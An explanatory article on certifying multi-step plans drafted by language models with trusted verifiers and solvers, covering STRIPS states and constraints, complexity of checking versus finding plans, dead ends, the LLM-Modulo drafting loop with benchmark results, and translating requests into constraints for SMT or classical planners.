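# Certifying multi-step plans drafted by language models with a trusted solver, and what the checking costs in time

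## What it means to certify that a plan is feasible

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a sequence of actions before carrying any of them out. It began around 1966, when researchers wanted a wheeled robot to act on its own. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, trace its usual way of describing actions to STRIPS, a planner that the Stanford Research Institute developed for that robot in 1971. Such a planner searches possible sequences of actions and returns one that obeys the rules in its input.

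A language model makes it easier to get a plan. Given a request in ordinary English, it can write a charging schedule for a battery or the steps to rebook a flight. But nothing guarantees that the schedule stays within the battery's capacity or that the rebooking follows the airline's refund rules. Certifying a plan means using a trusted program to establish, before anyone acts on it, that it breaks none of these limits or rules.

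### States, actions and hard constraints

A state describes the situation at one moment in enough detail to plan with. An action is something the system can do, and a transition is the change of state it causes, written s′ = δ(s, a), where taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Aiello and Georgievski illustrate this with a person, a door and a set of keys. Each state records whether the person is inside, whether they have the keys and whether the door is locked, so there are eight possible states. The person can open the locked door only in a state where they have the keys. For someone locked in without the keys, "get keys, open door, leave" is a plan only in that order.

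STRIPS describes each action with three lists: the facts that must hold beforehand (its preconditions), the facts it makes true, and the facts it makes false. Applying an action means checking its preconditions and then updating the state according to the other two lists.

Suppose a battery with a capacity of 10 kWh holds 6 kWh at the start. In each hour it either charges 2 kWh or discharges 3 kWh, and its owner needs it to hold at least 5 kWh after hour 4. The state consists of the hour and the charge. The two actions are charging and discharging, and each transition updates the charge and advances the hour by one.

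A hard constraint is a condition that every executed action or state must satisfy, with no trade-offs. The battery has two hard constraints. Its charge must stay between 0 and 10 kWh throughout, and it must be at least 5 kWh after hour 4. A feasible plan satisfies every hard constraint from the current state to the end of the horizon, which is the period the plan covers.

| Plan | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Result |
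|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| discharge, charge, charge, charge | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | feasible |
| charge, charge, charge, discharge | 8 | 10 | 12 | 9 | over capacity in hour 3 |
| discharge, discharge, charge, charge | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 kWh short after hour 4 |

Of the 16 possible four-hour sequences only three are feasible. Each has one discharge and three charges, with a charge in the last hour.

Planning researchers would usually call the 5 kWh a goal and keep the word "constraint" for the capacity limits. The distinction matters when reading published success rates. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) defines a plan as valid if it breaks no rule and successful if it also reaches the goal. In one test, DeepSeek V3, a model from 2024, had to find paths between two rooms on an 8×8 grid. With instructions alone, 16% of its plans were valid and none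 were successful. Sampling five answers and taking the majority raised these figures to 59% and 45%. A path can avoid every wall without reaching the target room, so validity alone can be worth very little. If a goal must be met, it is safest to write it into the constraints on the final state, as with the battery.

### Drafters, verifiers and solvers

The drafter is the untrusted source of proposed actions. It may be a language model, a learned policy (a function trained to choose actions) or a simple rule such as "charge whenever power is cheap". A verifier is a trusted program that checks whether an action or plan satisfies the constraints, and a solver is a trusted program that finds a feasible action or plan itself. Both work from a specification, the formal statement of the constraints and each action's effects. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues,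 2023) points out that guarantees of this sort apply to the model of a system and not to the system itself. For example, a verifier with the wrong figure for a battery's capacity can certify plans that the real battery cannot follow.

Most planning competitions use a verifier called VAL. According to *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), VAL simulates the plan and checks each action's preconditions. If the whole sequence runs, it compares the final state with the goal. Some verifiers return more than a yes or no. The one in *SafeInferCom* (2026), a system for robot task planning, labels a draft as valid, as safe but short of the goal, or as unsafe. If the draft fails, the verifier also returns the first failing step.

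A verifier is sound if every plan it accepts satisfies the specification, and complete if it accepts every plan that does. Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that rejects every plan is sound. For a solver, completeness means finding a feasible plan whenever one exists. In *Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) point out that when a language model is paired with external verifiers, soundness comes from the verifiers, while completeness depends on whether the model generates a correct plan. A model that drafts bad plans therefore wastes time or leaves the task undone, but it cannot make a sound verifier accept an infeasible plan.

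People usually trust a verifier because it is small. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, argue that a simple checker is easier to inspect than the planner that computed the plan. They concede that this argument weakens when actions have durations and overlap, because the rules for a correct plan become complicated and so does the checker. They therefore wrote a validator for such plans and proved, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that it implements their definition of a valid plan. A verifier is also easier to trust when it is independent of the solver. In the scheduling experiments of *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026), the verifier shares no code with the solver, does not rely on the solver's report of success, and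 recomputes feasibility from the original problem.

Most trusted solvers are one of four kinds of program. One is the classical planner, which takes an initial state, a goal, and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects. It returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, or reports failure.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a set of logical and arithmetic assertions and returns "sat" with values that make all of them true, or "unsat" if no such values exist. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) uses a school puzzle as its beginner's example: in 10 years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. The solver returns 18 for Alice's age and 14 for Bob's. For the battery, the unknowns would be each hour's action and charge, and the assertions would be the transitions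 and the limits.

An integer-programming solver takes a quantity to minimise, a set of linear inequalities and a list of unknowns that must be whole numbers. It returns values that satisfy the inequalities and make the quantity as small as possible, or reports that no values satisfy them. Let x be 1 in an hour of charging and 0 in an hour of discharging. The battery then holds 6 − 3t + 5(x₁ + … + xₜ) kWh after t hours. This must be between 5 and 10 after hour 4, which requires exactly three charges, and the capacity limit after hour 3 allows only two of them in the first three hours. Only the three feasible plans satisfy these inequalities, and the solver would use electricity prices to choose among them. Nearly all such solvers calculate with rounded numbers and accept tiny violations of the inequalities. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes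 a new mode of the solver SCIP that solves linear problems exactly.

A model checker takes a graph of states and transitions, together with a property in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "this always holds" or "this eventually happens". According to *Model checking* (2019), it goes through all the reachable states and returns either a proof that the property holds or a counterexample, a behaviour that breaks it. To get a plan from it, a user can give it the property that the battery can never satisfy its constraints, and any counterexample is a feasible plan.

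### Why checking is cheap and finding can be very hard

Checking a four-hour plan for the battery takes four additions and a few comparisons, and a 24-hour plan takes 24 additions. But there are 2²⁴ possible 24-hour plans, nearly 17 million, and each extra hour would double the number that a program trying them one by one has to check.

That isn't necessary for this battery. Discharging and charging leave 5 kWh in either order, so a program can merge the two histories and continue from the shared state. The problem becomes harder when the state consists of many interacting facts. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million possible "load" actions in a delivery problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, before anything has moved.

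Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long the program runs. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and computer scientists generally assume that no algorithm solves every instance of them quickly.

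Bylander proves that planning is this hard by representing each step of a memory-limited computer as a STRIPS action, so that a plan exists exactly when the computer's run ends in acceptance. A planner that was always fast could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Bylander also shows that polynomial memory is enough to determine whether a plan exists. A program can check whether N steps can lead from one state to another by trying every state as the halfway point and checking each half in the same way. The halving goes only about log N levels deep, so the program has to remember few states at once, though it may run for an extremely long time.

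The problem stays PSPACE-complete even when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. For actions with one of each, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* that it is still unknown whether the problem is in the easier class NP, whose solutions a program can check quickly.

*On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024) compares checking a classical plan with finding one. Checking takes polynomial time, because it only requires running the plan and testing whether it reaches the goal. Finding a plan within a length limit no greater than the size of the problem description is NP-complete. This bounded problem is probably the better comparison for a schedule with a fixed horizon, and the gap between checking and finding is still large. The paper also shows that it is much harder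 to certify that no shorter plan exists than to certify feasibility. Certifying that no shorter plan exists is coNP-complete, roughly as hard as proving that an NP problem has no solution.

Checking a plan usually takes little time relative to the plan's length, but some short problem descriptions have only exponentially long plans. Checking is also harder in hierarchical planning, where a plan must be a permitted breakdown of some larger task. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that checking is NP-complete there. Finding a plan, meanwhile, is often far easier than the worst case. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, observe that in almost all the standard test domains of their time, a program could in principle generate some plan, though not necessarily the shortest, in polynomial time. The complexity results limit what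 anyone can promise about solving time, but they do not predict it for a particular battery or airline.

### Dead ends

Suppose a verifier checks each of the battery's actions just before it is carried out. The first discharge leaves 3 kWh and the second leaves 0 kWh, both within limits. The battery can then charge at most twice, which brings it to 4 kWh when the owner needs 5. The second discharge was the mistake, but every action passes the check until hour 4, two hours later, when no action would pass.

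The empty battery after hour 2 breaks no constraint yet, but no feasible continuation exists from that state. Such a state is called a dead end. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, so a safety system must keep it out of every state from which it can no longer avoid going over.

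Certifying that a plan can be completed therefore takes more than certifying each step, and how much more depends on what the drafter supplies. If it supplies the whole plan, a verifier only has to run the remaining actions to confirm that the early ones lead to the goal. If it supplies just the first two actions, someone has to find the rest or show that there is none. A label such as *SafeInferCom*'s "safe but short of the goal" would fit both "discharge, discharge" and "discharge, charge", although only the second can still be completed.

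In general, certifying that a partial plan can be completed is as hard as planning, because the partial plan may be empty. Deciding whether an empty plan can be completed means deciding whether any plan exists, which is Bylander's problem. Finding out in advance whether a problem has dead ends is no easier. Hoffmann and Nebel prove that this question is also PSPACE-complete by adding to an arbitrary problem one action that restores the initial state from anywhere. Since that action always allows a return to the start, the enlarged problem has no dead ends exactly when the original has a plan.

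Particular problems can be much easier. An hour of charging adds 2 kWh, so the battery needs at least 3 kWh after hour 3 and at least 1 kWh after hour 2. If the specification includes those two minimums, a step-by-step check blocks the second discharge. Alshiekh and colleagues do the same thing on a larger scale, using a simplified model of the environment to work out in advance which states are still safe. Hoffmann and Nebel mention quick tests, based on whether actions can be undone, that prove many standard problems have no dead ends. Such tests fail when there are deadlines, because recharging a battery doesn't undo the time that has passed.

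When a solver finds that a state is a dead end, there is no plan to check as evidence. If an SMT solver returns "unsat" for the battery at 0 kWh, the user has to either trust the result or ask for a proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes an extension of the solver z3 that writes a certificate with each "unsat", listing small justified steps that a separate checker can verify. The checker also confirms that the proof uses no assumptions beyond the assertions in the original query.

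### Three times and four arrangements

Drafting time is how long the drafter takes to produce its proposal, checking time is how long the verifier takes to accept or reject it, and solving time is how long the solver takes to find a feasible plan. Published figures sometimes combine them. For example, checking that a partial plan can be completed may include a full run of the solver, and most of the time reported for that check is then solving time.

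Many designs replace a rejected draft with a trusted action, called the fallback, which the solver usually computes. If the verifier accepts a share p of the drafts and the solver handles the rest from scratch, the average time is drafting + checking + (1 − p) × solving. This is faster than calling the solver every time only if drafting and checking together take less than p × solving. For example, if drafting takes two seconds and solving takes one, using the model can't save time even if the verifier accepts every draft.

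Designers have used the trusted program in four ways. A verifier can accept or reject a whole plan drafted by the language model. The model can instead write the constraints in a formal language and leave the planning to a solver. A shield can check each action just before the system takes it, and block or replace the action if it is unsafe. Or the system can execute the longest certified prefix of a draft, meaning its first k actions, and call the solver only for the rest.

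## First view: the model drafts a whole plan and a verifier accepts or rejects it

In the simplest arrangement, the language model writes a complete plan and a verifier runs it from start to finish. If the plan fails, the model writes another. The best-known version is LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024 and named after satisfiability modulo theories.

Supporters of this view argue that language models are good at guessing plans and bad at checking them. A model has learned from descriptions of a huge range of activities, so it can suggest something plausible even where nobody has written a formal planning problem, but it has more trouble fitting the steps together. In their tests on standard planning problems, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal.

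Kambhampati and colleagues argue against relying on a model to fix this by criticising its own plans. Many researchers had hoped this would work because checking a plan is usually easier than finding one. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that this is true of algorithms but need not hold for a model that writes something resembling a check without carrying it out. In experiments they cite, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was no better at checking colourings than at producing them, and criticising its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that an external program should decide whether to accept a plan.

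### The loop, step by step

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, built such a loop for four scheduling tasks. In one example, a user wants a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach on a budget of $1,400. The prompt to GPT-4o-mini contains this request, a sample itinerary, and data on flights, restaurants and accommodation.

The model must draft a whole itinerary in JSON, a structured text format, with a labelled entry for each day's transport, meals and lodging, so that a program can read it. Where critics need different formats, Kambhampati and colleagues add a translation step for each one, which a language model can perform.

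A format critic first checks that the draft is readable. The draft then goes to the other critics, programs that each check one kind of constraint. In the Myrtle Beach example, they found that the booking was shorter than the room's minimum stay and that the breakfast on day 3 was not in the data. A controller combines the errors into one message. The model then receives the original request, its rejected itinerary and the message, and drafts again. The loop ends when every critic accepts a plan or when it reaches its limit, here ten rounds. If no plan passes within that limit, the user gets none.

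Kambhampati and colleagues let language models critique style or the user's softer preferences, but not hard constraints. They also keep people out of the cycle of drafting and checking, because someone who keeps prompting a model until the answer looks right may be supplying the answer without noticing. Instead, an expert helps build the critics once for each type of problem, and the user helps complete the request.

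### Why the guarantee covers only what comes out

The loop releases only plans that the hard critics accept, so it is sound if the critics are sound and together cover the whole specification. It would still be sound if the drafter produced random text, but it would almost never return a plan.

Completeness requires the model to produce a valid plan within the budget and the critics to recognise it. In calendar scheduling, the benchmark's own checker failed to recognise some valid plans because it compared each answer with a single reference solution, even when a problem had several valid meeting times. Gundawar and colleagues rewrote the checker to accept all of them. More often, the model failed to draft a valid plan. GPT-4o-mini solved none of the 200 hardest trip-planning problems, which involved ten cities, either without the loop or after ten rounds of it.

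The loop also can't distinguish a problem with no solution from one that is too hard for the model. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 100 block-stacking problems with impossible goals. The model correctly called 27% unsolvable. For 54% it wrote a full plan, which was necessarily wrong. A verifier would reject all of those plans, but the loop would then run to its limit and return nothing, as it does when a solution exists but the model can't find it. Someone who needs to know that no plan exists has to use a complete solver.

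### How many drafts it should take

Suppose each draft is valid with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the kth draft is the first valid one is (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹p, and the average number of drafts needed is 1/p. The chance that n drafts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep that chance at or below ε, the budget must allow at least ln ε / ln(1 − p) drafts.

Three of the battery's 16 four-hour plans are feasible, so a drafter that picks at random has a 3/16 chance of success on each draft. It needs 5.3 drafts on average, and the chance that ten drafts all fail is 12.5%. If it avoids repeating rejected plans, that chance falls to 3.6%, and it succeeds by the fourteenth draft at the latest.

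An error message can rule out more than the rejected plan, but this only helps if the model uses the message. For example, "charge, charge, charge, discharge" exceeds the battery's capacity in hour 3, and so does every other plan that starts with three charges. In a 24-hour schedule, this one message would exclude 2²¹ plans, about two million.

In practice drafts are not independent, because some problems are harder than others. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on half of its problems and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 40%, so the formula gives 99.4% after ten drafts, but the true figure is 50%. If the drafts on each problem are independent but the problems differ in difficulty, the true figure is always lower than the formula gives for the average p.

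Repeated drafts can also be too similar. Gundawar and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to 0. At that setting, a model given the same prompt tends to write nearly the same answer, so nearly all the variety between drafts must come from the error messages. GPT-4o-mini's first drafts solved 36.9% of the calendar problems. Ten independent drafts at that rate would have solved 99%, but the loop reached only 61.6%.

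### What the experiments of 2024 found

The loop's early results depended heavily on how well the model could guess. Kambhampati and colleagues report that with up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, the model solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld, where a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, and 70% in a delivery domain. When meaningless names replaced the usual ones in Blocksworld, it solved only about 10%, although the puzzle was the same.

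Gundawar and colleagues then tested three models on 180 travel itineraries, 1,600 multi-city trips, 1,000 plans for meeting friends around a city, and 1,000 calendar problems. The table gives success rates with direct prompting and after up to ten rounds of the loop.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 3% → 15% | 8% → 24% | 4% → 25% |
| Multi-city trips | 6% → 12% | 3% → 40% | 39% → 47% |
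| Meeting friends | 33% → 52% | 49% → 60% | 57% → 70% |
| Calendar scheduling | 37% → 62% | 56% → 83% | 73% → 89% |

The loop helped every model on every task, but even the best model left three quarters of the travel problems unsolved. In the task of meeting friends, a plan could pass the critic and still count as a failure, because the goal is to meet as many friends as possible and the critic checks only that each meeting can take place.

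Valmeekam and colleagues put o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, in the same kind of loop. The table gives the results on their hardest problem sets and the cost of running each whole set. The fifth column gives the result of applying the formula above to the success rate without the loop.

| Task | Without loop | With loop | Rounds | If drafts were independent | Cost without → with loop |
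|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more steps | 24% | 98% | 7 | 85% | $52 → $139 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 13% | 44% | 7 | 61% | $43 → $203 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | 10 | over 99% | $27 → $56 |
| Travel itineraries | 10% | 65% | 10 | 65% | $68 → $432 |
| Trips, ten cities | 4% | 16% | 4 | 15% | $131 → $535 |

In Blocksworld, the result beat the independent figure. Differences in difficulty can only pull the result below that figure, so this suggests that the error messages made later drafts better than the first. The loop cost 2.7 times as much there but produced four times as many correct plans. In Sokoban, the extra drafts raised the cost proportionally more than the number of correct plans. On ten-city trips, Valmeekam and colleagues stopped after four rounds because of the cost.

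A cheap model in a loop could sometimes match an expensive one. In calendar scheduling, o1-mini, the smaller version of o1-preview, solved 94% of the test set for $2.70. GPT-4o-mini reached 97% in a loop of 50 rounds for $2.48, and every answer it returned had passed the verifier. The result is less impressive because each problem asks for one free meeting slot within at most five days, and a short program could try them all. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that where a solver can handle a problem, using it can be orders of magnitude more efficient. They see more use for the loop where no single solver covers everything that matters, such as in NASA mission planning, where each specialist can at most say they have no objection to a plan.

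### What the error message should contain

A critic can reject a plan without explanation, name one fault, or list every fault. Gundawar and colleagues compared these options on calendar scheduling with GPT-4o-mini. Rejection without explanation did consistently worse than listing every fault, but naming only the first fault worked about as well as listing them all. Showing the model more of its earlier failed plans also helped, though showing more than ten added little. Including the earlier criticisms with those plans made no significant difference, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the model not repeating failed plans.

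Asking for several plans at a time produced the biggest gain in these tests, raising the success rate after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%. Part of the improvement must come simply from having more drafts to check.

For classical planning problems, VAL can provide the error message. It can report the first action whose preconditions don't hold when the plan reaches it, which is the smallest i for which aᵢ is not among the actions available in state sᵢ. Kumar and Cohen use the same definition with their own simulators. They ignore everything after the first failing action because an impossible action has no resulting state against which to judge the rest. If every action runs but the final state doesn't satisfy the goal, VAL reports that instead.

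The first failing action isn't always the mistake. The battery plan "discharge, discharge, charge, charge" reaches a dead end even though no action fails. The verifier checks the whole plan and rejects it before the battery does anything, so a dead end requires another draft but does no harm.

Developers can also use these reports before the model starts planning. Kumar and Cohen collected first failing actions on 60 training problems, worked out the correct response to each, and added those corrections to the prompt as short examples. On the 8×8 grid described earlier, DeepSeek V3 then produced valid plans 89% of the time in a single attempt, compared with 59% for majority voting, and all of these valid plans reached the goal.

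Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a small model with VAL's verdicts as rewards: +1 for a valid plan that reaches the goal, +0.1 for one that runs but misses it, and −0.1 for an unmet precondition. Training levelled off in half the usual number of passes through the data, but the resulting model produced no valid plans in two domains missing from its training. Their ordinary fine-tuned model also produced none there, though 82.9% of its plans in familiar domains were valid. Such a small model could draft one airline's rebookings reliably and with little compute, but be useless for other tasks.

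### Letting users edit the rules

Most people can't write a formal specification. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts one from an ordinary request and lets the user correct it. In the running example, a counsellor must take three family members to another room one at a time, and two of the possible pairs must never be left alone together.

GPT-4 picks out the rules in the request and fits each one to a template, such as "A must happen before B" or "this must never happen". It translates the rules into temporal logic and then back into English, and the user ticks the correct ones. GPT-4 also drafts the plan and translates it into the language of the model checker PRISM, which reports any broken rules to both the user and GPT-4. The system allows three drafts before it prompts the user to change something.

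Each rule has a strictness slider. At 100% the rule is a hard constraint. At lower settings the system includes the rule in only some of its checks, and a plan that breaks it can still pass with a warning. One participant chose 70% for the rule that nobody travels without an escort. That may be reasonable for a family's weekly calendar, but the system no longer guarantees that the plan follows that rule.

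Twelve people tried VeriPlan and rated it significantly higher than GPT-4 alone for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, but Lee and colleagues did not measure how many of the plans were valid. When the participants used a version that didn't let them correct the rules, five of the twelve gave up after at most two attempts. One of the five said that with the wrong rules, they would have to check every plan by hand anyway.

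### Splitting hard tasks

*SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) is a planning system for robots and other machines, designed to avoid wasting drafts on tasks that are too difficult. It estimates difficulty from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of its own answer. If their average falls below a threshold, the system splits the goal wherever it contains "and", and plans for each part in turn.

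For example, a goal with three finished stacks of blocks becomes three smaller goals. The model plans for the first, a verifier checks that plan, and the plan's end state becomes the starting point for the second. If the second fails too many times, the system looks for a different plan for the first. When the smaller goals interfere with each other, the system shows their plans to the model as worked examples and asks for a new plan for the whole goal, instead of joining the plans together.

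The verifier uses the SMT solver Z3 to check conditions on individual steps and the tool Spot to check rules about order, such as visiting cities C and D before G. In one Blocksworld example, GPT-4o drafted a plan that put block 5 on block 3 while block 2 was still on block 3. The verifier reported only that step 2 violated the precondition of "stack". The next step was also impossible, since it lifted a block with another on top of it. The second draft had 12 steps and fixed both errors.

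Xu and colleagues tested the system on 50 Blocksworld problems with 5 to 13 blocks. It solved more problems than the same loop without goal splitting, and the loop without splitting did better when the messages gave reasons. Success still fell as the number of blocks grew, because splitting the goal makes it smaller but leaves all the blocks in the problem. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, both old by 2026, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the success rates.

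It is unclear how best to predict which tasks will be too hard for a language model. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found that a decades-old planning heuristic, which ignores everything that actions make false, predicts the length of the shortest plan very well. But when they used difficulty scores like this one to decide whether to give each problem to a language model or a planner, the choice of score mattered less than calibrating it to the particular model's past results.

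### Do newer models still need a verifier?

The obvious objection to using a verifier is that current models plan well enough by themselves, and there is now good evidence that the best ones plan very well. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains from a planning competition and checked every plan with VAL. The problems were hard, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The models had no tools, and each classical planner had 30 minutes per problem.

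| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu (planner) | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| Total (360) | 234 | 205 | 245 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, which had won one track of the 2023 competition. GPT-3.5 solved none of the same problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Some of the valid plans had several hundred steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when all the names were replaced with random strings, whereas the performance of the 2024 models had fallen sharply after the same change. The title of Kambhampati and colleagues' paper claims that language models can't plan, which is out of date.

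Their argument for a verifier has held up better. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce valid plans for 115 problems, or 32%, and GPT-5 failed on 43%. A classical planner that fails normally returns no plan, but a language model may return an invalid plan that looks like its valid ones, so VAL was needed to identify Gemini's 245 valid plans. A verifier is still needed at much higher success rates. Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview was right 97.8% of the time on easy Blocksworld problems, which leaves about 13 wrong plans among 600.

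Adding constraints makes models less reliable. In *LEXICON*, Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025) added rules such as "the green door must stay locked" to ordinary planning problems, choosing rules that made the shortest plan longer. In Blocksworld, OpenAI's o3 found a shortest plan for 76% of problems with one such rule, 30% with three, and none with ten. Finding a shortest plan is a stricter test than finding a valid one, but with ten rules, most models failed to find any valid plan for most problems. GPT-5 also got worse as the rules accumulated. For a battery or an airline, this matters more than performance on unconstrained puzzles.

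Wording can also affect whether a plan is valid. When Debnath and colleagues gradually replaced the meaningful names in Blocksworld with uninformative ones, the share of valid plans from the model they tested fell from 67.5% to 40%. The model never declined to answer, so the user would have had no warning.

All this makes it hard to quote a single rejection rate. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, a verifier would have rejected none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans in Spanner and two thirds in Sokoban, counting problems with no plan as rejections. Stronger models released since then probably have lower rejection rates. Anyone who wants to estimate the savings from drafting should measure the acceptance rate on their own problems, with all their constraints included.

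After a rejection, the next plan can also come from a different planner. Scorpion Maidu did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro in four domains. Choosing the better of the two in each domain, with hindsight, would have solved 279 of the 360 problems, 34 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro solved alone.

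## Second view: the model writes the constraints and a solver finds the plan

When a trusted solver can handle a problem, a language model can translate the user's request into formal constraints and leave the planning to the solver. Every plan the solver returns then satisfies those constraints. The solver can also find the best plan instead of just a valid one, and it can show that no plan exists, which a loop of drafting and checking can't do. The weak point is the translation, because the solver enforces only the constraints in its input.

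The argument assumes that models translate better than they search. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) tested search on power grids. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters had to set every generator's output at the lowest cost while balancing power at each point of the network. Whatever their size or training, they met only about 55–60% of the constraints. They mostly failed on the power balance, where every value depends on others. Bernier and colleagues tested no frontier models, which would probably do better.

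### LLM+P

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. It uses PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, which splits a problem into two files. The domain file lists the actions with their preconditions and effects, and the problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. An expert writes the domain file once. For each request, GPT-4 writes a problem file, a classical planner called Fast Downward finds the plan, and GPT-4 translates the plan into English.

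Across seven domains with 20 problems each, none of the files GPT-4 wrote without an example led to a correct plan. In one Blocksworld file, it invented a term for the robot's empty arm and left out the fact that one block was on the table. When GPT-4 was given one example per domain, the solver found the shortest plan for 90% of Blocksworld problems and 85% of problems about storing crates. GPT-4 planning by itself found a valid plan of any length for only 30% and 25% of them.

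In a domain where robots paint floor tiles, the system solved none of the problems. GPT-4's files left out which tiles were next to each other, so the robots could not move and the planner found no plan. The missing plan makes that kind of mistake visible, but a file that misstates the goal can produce a plan that looks fine.

### A travel request as variables and constraints

Suppose someone in Boston wants a weekend in Chicago, flying out on Friday and back on Sunday. They want non-stop flights, a four-star hotel and a museum visit on Saturday, for at most $700 in total. The museum and the alternative, a park, are both free. The other prices are as follows.

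| Choice | Cheaper option | Dearer option |
|---|---|---|
| Flight out | $110, one stop | $180, non-stop |
| Flight back | $120, one stop | $200, non-stop |
| Hotel, per night | $90, three stars | $150, four stars |

Let o, r and h be 1 if the traveller takes the dearer flight out, flight back and hotel, and 0 otherwise. Let m be 1 for the museum and 0 for the park. The cheapest trip costs $410, including two nights in the hotel, so the total cost in dollars is

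C = 410 + 70o + 80r + 120h.

| Part of the request | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Non-stop flights | o = 1 and r = 1 |
| Four-star hotel | h = 1 |
| Museum on Saturday | m = 1 |
| At most $700 | C ≤ 700 |

An SMT solver returns "sat" with all four variables equal to 1, which gives a cost of $680. The language model can then write this up as an itinerary.

If the traveller has only $600, the solver returns "unsat". That result alone doesn't show which constraints conflict, but many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that can't all hold together. Here the core consists of the non-stop flights, the four-star hotel and the budget. It doesn't include the museum, so skipping the museum wouldn't make the trip feasible.

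Dropping any one of the three constraints makes the trip possible. The model can look up the prices and suggest raising the budget to $680, taking the three-star hotel for a total of $560, or accepting a stop on the way home, which brings the cost to exactly $600. The solver can't choose among these, since the choice depends on what the traveller cares about. Once the traveller chooses, the model changes the constraint and runs the solver again. A request may contain several separate conflicts, so this can take more than one round.

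### The travel-planning study

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* and tested it on the travel benchmark from the previous section. The model first writes the formalization as steps in English. For a five-day trip to two cities, one step puts the first of three journeys on day 0, the last on day 4, and the second somewhere in between. The model then turns each step into code for the solver Z3, here t₀ = 0, t₂ = 4 and t₀ < t₁ < t₂. Its prompt contains three worked requests that people wrote by hand.

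The table gives the results for 1,000 test requests, all of which had a solution.

| Method | Returned a plan | Returned a plan that met every constraint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 100% | 4.4% |
| Mistral Large with solver | 69.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 with solver | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus with solver | 95.4% | 93.9% |

On the benchmark's smaller validation set, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 both reached 93.3% with the solver, compared with 65% for the newer o1-preview in the loop of drafting and checking.

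The kind of failure also changed. GPT-4 alone always returned an itinerary, and more than nine in ten were wrong. With the solver and Claude 3 Opus, about one in 60 returned plans was wrong, and most failures left the user with no plan. Some plans can still be wrong because the solver works from the model's code, not from the request.

Hao and colleagues then tested impossible requests. They wrote 39 for international Christmas trips, where the problem was the budget, the airline, the lack of non-stop flights or the type of attraction. They also altered 12 benchmark requests to make them impossible. In one example, the solver reported that the first flight was invalid. The model looked it up, found no flights from St. Petersburg to Rockford, searched for cities that did have flights, and suggested one of them.

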